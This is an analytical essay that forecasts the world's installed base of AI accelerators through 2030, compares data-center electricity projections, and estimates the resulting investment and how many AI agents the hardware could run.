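If future errors are about as large as past ones, chip designers will probably have delivered between 450 million and 2 billion H100e by the end of 2030, up from about 32 million in mid-2026. The range is wide because even a modest error in yearly growth compounds over four and a half years. Current forecasts of electricity use fit only the lower half of this range. Either those forecasts are too low or chip deliveries will soon grow more slowly.

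### Current projections

AMD's forecast of a $2 trillion market for AI chips by 2030 converts roughly to 500 million H100e bought in that year alone, if a dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. At the price of a B200, an H100e costs about $15,000 today, and at that rate it would cost about $4,000 in 2030. Deliveries would have to double every year from perhaps 32 million H100e in 2026 to reach 500 million. Epoch AI's 2024 study of limits to AI training implies a total installed base of 300 million to 1.2 billion H100e in 2030.

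EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) has low, medium and high scenarios in which data centers use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, or roughly 380–790 TWh. It also gives the range as roughly 45–94 GW, which is close to the data centers' average draw.

A chart by EPRI compares nine projections for the US. Six are EPRI's own, three of them new and three from 2024, and the others come from the consultancy BCG, the investment bank Jefferies and the IEA. The slowest growth rate in EPRI's 2024 scenarios implies that data centers would use about 196 TWh in 2030, a quarter of the new high scenario. US data centers already used about that much in 2024, so the slowest scenario is no longer plausible. EPRI's highest new scenario is still twice its lowest.

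EPRI raised its projections by about 60%, mainly because developers had announced or started many new projects. Forecasts based on this kind of evidence are usually too high. EPRI knows this and advises planners to treat announced capacity as "a pipeline indicator" rather than a forecast of near-term peak demand.

Berkeley Lab's central estimate of US data-center electricity use in 2030 is 649 TWh. Smith and colleagues put data centers at 11.8% of US electricity use that year, with a range of 9.5–15.3%. If all other electricity use is the same in every scenario, that range is about 510–880 TWh. S&P Global reported in August 2025 that, according to an EPRI analysis, US power demand from AI alone could exceed 50 GW by 2030. The analysis included a 5 GW project called Stargate that EPRI said might already have been canceled.

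| Projection for 2030 | Date | Amount | Recent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World market for AI chips, AMD | September 2026 | $2 trillion | $161 billion for Nvidia alone in 2025 |
| Installed base, implied by Epoch AI's study | August 2024 | 0.3–1.2 billion H100e | 32 million in mid-2026 |
| US data centers, EPRI | 2026 | 380–790 TWh | 177–192 TWh in 2024 |
| US data centers, Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | 649 TWh | 192 TWh in 2024 |
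| US power for AI alone, EPRI | August 2025 | over 50 GW | about 5 GW in 2025 |
| World data centers, IEA | April 2026 | 950 TWh | 485 TWh in 2025 |

The Berkeley Lab and IEA projections conflict. Berkeley Lab expects US use to rise by 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the IEA's 2025 projection had world use rising by 530 TWh over the same years, with the United States and China accounting for almost 80% of the increase. Their combined increase would be about 420 TWh, less than Berkeley Lab expects for the US alone. The IEA has since raised its world total by only 5 TWh.

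Chen and colleagues also forecast that the data centers of six large technology companies will use 239–295 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 118 TWh in 2024. That growth of 13–17% a year looks low, because electricity use grew 17% in 2025 across all the world's data centers and 50% in those focused on AI.

The number of projections isn't a good measure of their certainty, because so many date from the same boom. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) cites reviews that found well over 100 studies of data-center energy since 2007, nearly half of them published since 2024.

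### How growth errors compound

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power delivered each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues for the 4.5 years from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, quarterly deliveries will reach about 62 times their mid-2026 level (2.5^4.5). At 1.6-fold annual growth, they will reach about 8 times that level. The difference between the two growth rates compounds to a more than sevenfold difference in quarterly deliveries by the end of 2030.

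Respected sources already differ by this much. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, May 2026) projected that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size would grow 3.4-fold a year until 2032, the same rate as its estimate for computing power. Over 4.5 years, that rate would multiply capacity by about 246, four times as much as the 2.5-fold rate would. The 3.4-fold rate is close to the average since 2022.

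The installed base is less sensitive because deliveries are already large relative to it. Chip designers delivered about 12 million H100e in the first half of 2026. The next table starts with the 32 million H100e in place by mid-2026 and adds nine more half-years of deliveries, multiplying each half-year's deliveries by the square root of the yearly growth factor to get the next.

| Yearly growth in deliveries | Pace of deliveries, end of 2030 | Installed base, end of 2030 |
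|---|---|---|
| None | same as in mid-2026 | 140 million H100e |
| 1.6-fold | 8 times | 450 million H100e |
| 2-fold | 23 times | 920 million H100e |
| 2.5-fold | 62 times | 2.0 billion H100e |

Even if deliveries stopped growing, the installed base would more than quadruple. Chips delivered by mid-2026 hardly affect the result, since they would make up only 7% of the 450 million in the second row.

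### From past errors to a range

For 18 forecasts of accelerators, packaging, memory and total computing capacity made more than a year ahead, the annualized errors have a geometric mean of about 1.2. Ignoring direction, the typical error is a factor of about 1.25 a year (calculated from the root mean square of the errors' logarithms, using the midpoint where a score was a range).

A reasonable middle forecast is that deliveries double every year, which matches AMD's market estimate. The installed base in 2030 would then be 920 million H100e, within the range that Epoch AI's 2024 study implies. Dividing and multiplying the annual growth factor by 1.25 gives 1.6 and 2.5, which puts the installed base between 450 million and 2.0 billion H100e.

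This calculation assumes that forecasts for 2030 will be about as inaccurate as those made since 2022, that they are equally likely to be too high or too low, and that the error in growth is the same every year. It also assumes that the mid-2026 count is right, and an error in that count could move both ends of the range by about 20%. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the outcome has about a two-in-three chance of falling inside the range. A 95% range would run from 240 million to 4.7 billion H100e. Neither probability is very reliable, because the 18 forecasts may contain no more information than two or three independent ones.

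The 2030 range depends most on the assumed direction of forecast errors. If forecasts keep being too low by the average amount, deliveries will grow 2.4-fold a year instead of doubling, and the installed base will reach about 1.7 billion H100e. Correcting today's forecasts for past bias is therefore almost the same as assuming that the current trend of 2.5-fold annual growth will continue to 2030.

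### The electricity and money this would take

The rated power of accelerators fell from about 1,250 watts per H100e at the end of 2022 to about 600 at the end of 2025, a decline of about 22% a year. Doubling the 2025 figure to include the rest of the data center, and assuming the same rate of decline, gives about 350 watts per H100e in 2030. The table also assumes that facilities draw half their rated power on average.

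The investment figures start from an estimate listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* that investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. If each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, investment has to grow less than deliveries, but still by a lot. The last column shows investment as a share of today's GDP, so economic growth would lower the shares somewhat.

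| Yearly growth in deliveries | Rated facility power, world | Electricity for AI, world | US investment, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 160 GW | 700 TWh a year | 3.6% of today's GDP |
| 2-fold | 320 GW | 1,400 TWh a year | 10% |
| 2.5-fold | 700 GW | 3,100 TWh a year | 27% |

Data centers used about 350 TWh in 2022, before most AI chips arrived. Adding that to the first row gives 1,050 TWh, slightly above the IEA's forecast of 950 TWh for all data centers in 2030. Adding it to the last row gives 3.6 times the IEA's forecast. Masanet cites a projection that data centers will use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. In the last row, AI alone would use about 10%.

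Recent electricity forecasts have been off by much less than that. If the IEA's forecast is too low by 10% a year, data centers will use about 1,460 TWh in 2030. Other computing would take 350 TWh of that, and the rest would power about 720 million H100e. For the installed base to reach 2 billion, chips' energy efficiency would have to improve much faster than it has in the past, or the IEA's forecast would have to be off by far more than its earlier ones were.

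### Why the lowest forecast is usually too high

Some analysts forecast each input separately and use the lowest figure as their forecast for output, since the scarcest input limits output. Suppose packaging, memory, power and money are each forecast to allow 100 units of computing in 2030, and each forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low. This method gives a forecast of 100 units, but output reaches 100 only if all four inputs allow it. If the forecast errors are independent, the chance of that is one in 16.

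There is an even chance that all four inputs reach the median outcome, so each must have a 0.84 chance of reaching it, because 0.84⁴ is about one-half. On a bell curve, 0.84 is the chance that a value falls no more than one standard deviation below the median. If one standard deviation is a factor of 1.5, the median outcome is 100 ÷ 1.5, or about 67. A forecast of 100 would therefore be about 50% too high, even though each of the four input forecasts was unbiased.

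The problem gets worse the further ahead the forecast looks. An error of a factor of 1.25 per year compounds to a factor of 2.7 over 4.5 years, and if each input were that uncertain, the median outcome would be only 37.

In practice, though, the inputs tend to exceed or miss their forecasts together, because demand for AI drives investment in packaging lines, memory factories and power plants alike. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the factor stays at the original 1.5, the median outcome rises from 67 to about 75. The higher median doesn't make the forecast safer, because all four inputs are also more likely to fall short at once.

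Companies also move money and engineers to whatever is scarce. If this closed half the gap between each input and the average of the four inputs, the median would be about 81. Companies can close more of the gap by 2030 for some inputs than for others, because packaging lines are much quicker to add than memory factories or gas plants.

Inputs are also rarely all equally scarce. If one input is forecast to allow 100 units and the other three 200 each, the median outcome is about 95, so the lowest forecast is too high by only about 5%.

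The range of 450 million to 2 billion H100e needs no further reduction for packaging or memory shortages. Most of the errors behind it compare forecasts with what companies sold or built, so they already include the effect of past shortages. They include little effect from limits on power and money, because neither has yet held back world deliveries for long. Those limits are good reasons to think the lower half of the range is more likely.

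### Will forecasts be too low again?

Growth in deliveries has slowed sharply since 2023, so a forecaster now has less room to underestimate it. The base is also much larger. Doubling deliveries after 2026 means finding buyers for more than 30 million additional H100e, compared with about a million in 2023.

Those buyers are running short of their own cash. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep expanding. But in an August case study of Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading AI companies. Both findings could be right, since companies can borrow for a few years before lenders want to see profits.

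AI revenue would have to grow very fast to repay the spending on chips. According to Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, the combined revenue of the leading AI developers has been growing fivefold a year and would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 at that pace. But they calculate that the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year at current prices, even if only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers. If customers don't want that much computing power, prices will fall or chips will sit idle, and orders for 2028 and later will probably shrink.

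Forecasts for 2030 may again be too low, because chip suppliers and data-center builders have both expanded quickly. TSMC repeatedly exceeded its own packaging plans. The record power capacity of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. These sites have the most funding and the best locations, so the rest of the industry may not keep up, but they show that the grid is not a fixed limit.

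Demand may also be growing faster than supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the number of tokens (words or parts of words) Google processed had grown about tenfold in a year, as had an estimate for all providers. Anthropic was cutting its customers' quotas at peak hours. But five months later, Li and Bye warned of a possible glut. The tenfold figure may overstate demand for expensive chips, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens came from small, cheap models.

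The financial argument seems stronger. Past forecasters underestimated how much suppliers could build for customers who could easily pay. If deliveries kept growing 2.5-fold a year, US investment in AI computing would reach about a quarter of today's GDP by the end of 2030. Faster factories wouldn't make that affordable without much cheaper computing or a large increase in what AI earns. Deliveries could still grow at that rate for another year or two, so forecasts for 2027 may well be too low again even if those for 2030 are not.

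### Why capacity for agents can grow faster

Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Computing power, measured in 8-bit operations per second, grew 2.6-fold, so the average H100e could run almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes the index behind the estimate. Running an agent takes more than arithmetic, so the index also accounts for memory and for communication between chips. Memory matters because a model writes its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from high-bandwidth memory.

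Epoch AI used the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights that take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB200 chips takes about 0.9 milliseconds to read all the weights, and each read serves every user whose request the rack is handling at that moment. The chips must also read a separate record of each user's conversation. With 8,000 tokens of input per request and fewer than about 870 users on the rack, reading takes longer than calculating. In that case, faster memory would let the rack produce more tokens even without faster arithmetic.

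New chips don't always improve in this way. A GB300 rack does 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than a GB200 rack but reads its memory at the same speed. Epoch AI estimated in May that the world's memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its computing power 3.4-fold. It argued that the slower-growing of the two would determine the long-run pace, because arithmetic becomes the limit once memory is fast enough. The 4.6-fold figure is therefore a poor basis for a 2030 projection. Over 4.5 years, it would multiply capacity by about 960, compared with 74 for 2.6-fold annual growth.

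### How many copies of a model could run?

If each copy of a model continues to need the same amount of hardware, the number of copies grows in proportion to the installed base. Li and Bye provide a starting point. They took projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GB300-class chips that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents (continuously running sessions of a top model) each chip could run.

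Those agents would work as many hours as 140–700 million full-time employees. An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as 4.2 people with 40-hour weeks, so the estimate is 33–167 million agents running at once. This comparison covers only hours, and agents often work faster than people, with varying quality.

If deliveries double every year, the installed base will be about 110 million H100e at the end of 2027, close to the 100 million that Dean forecast. The 2030 range is 4 to 19 times as large. Scaling up Li and Bye's figures gives between 140 million and 3 billion copies of a top model in 2030, if every accelerator in the world ran nothing else. If agents got a fifth of the computing power, there would be about 30 to 600 million copies.

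Much of that spread is unrelated to chip supply. In Epoch AI's May figures, output depends heavily on the length of each request. The GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's computing power, could produce 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000, as in a long coding session. At 35 tokens a second for each user, that is enough for about 570 million copies of the model with the shorter input and 14 million with the longer. This 40-fold difference is much larger than the gap between the low and high ends of the chip range.

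The choice of model matters about as much. Li and Bye calculate that the hardware made through 2027 could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less compute than top models. That is 11 to 57 times their estimate for top models. Models that need less compute have been catching up quickly with what the best ones could do a year or so earlier. By 2030 the world could therefore run far more than 3 billion copies of a model as capable as today's best, even if chip deliveries are at the bottom of the range.
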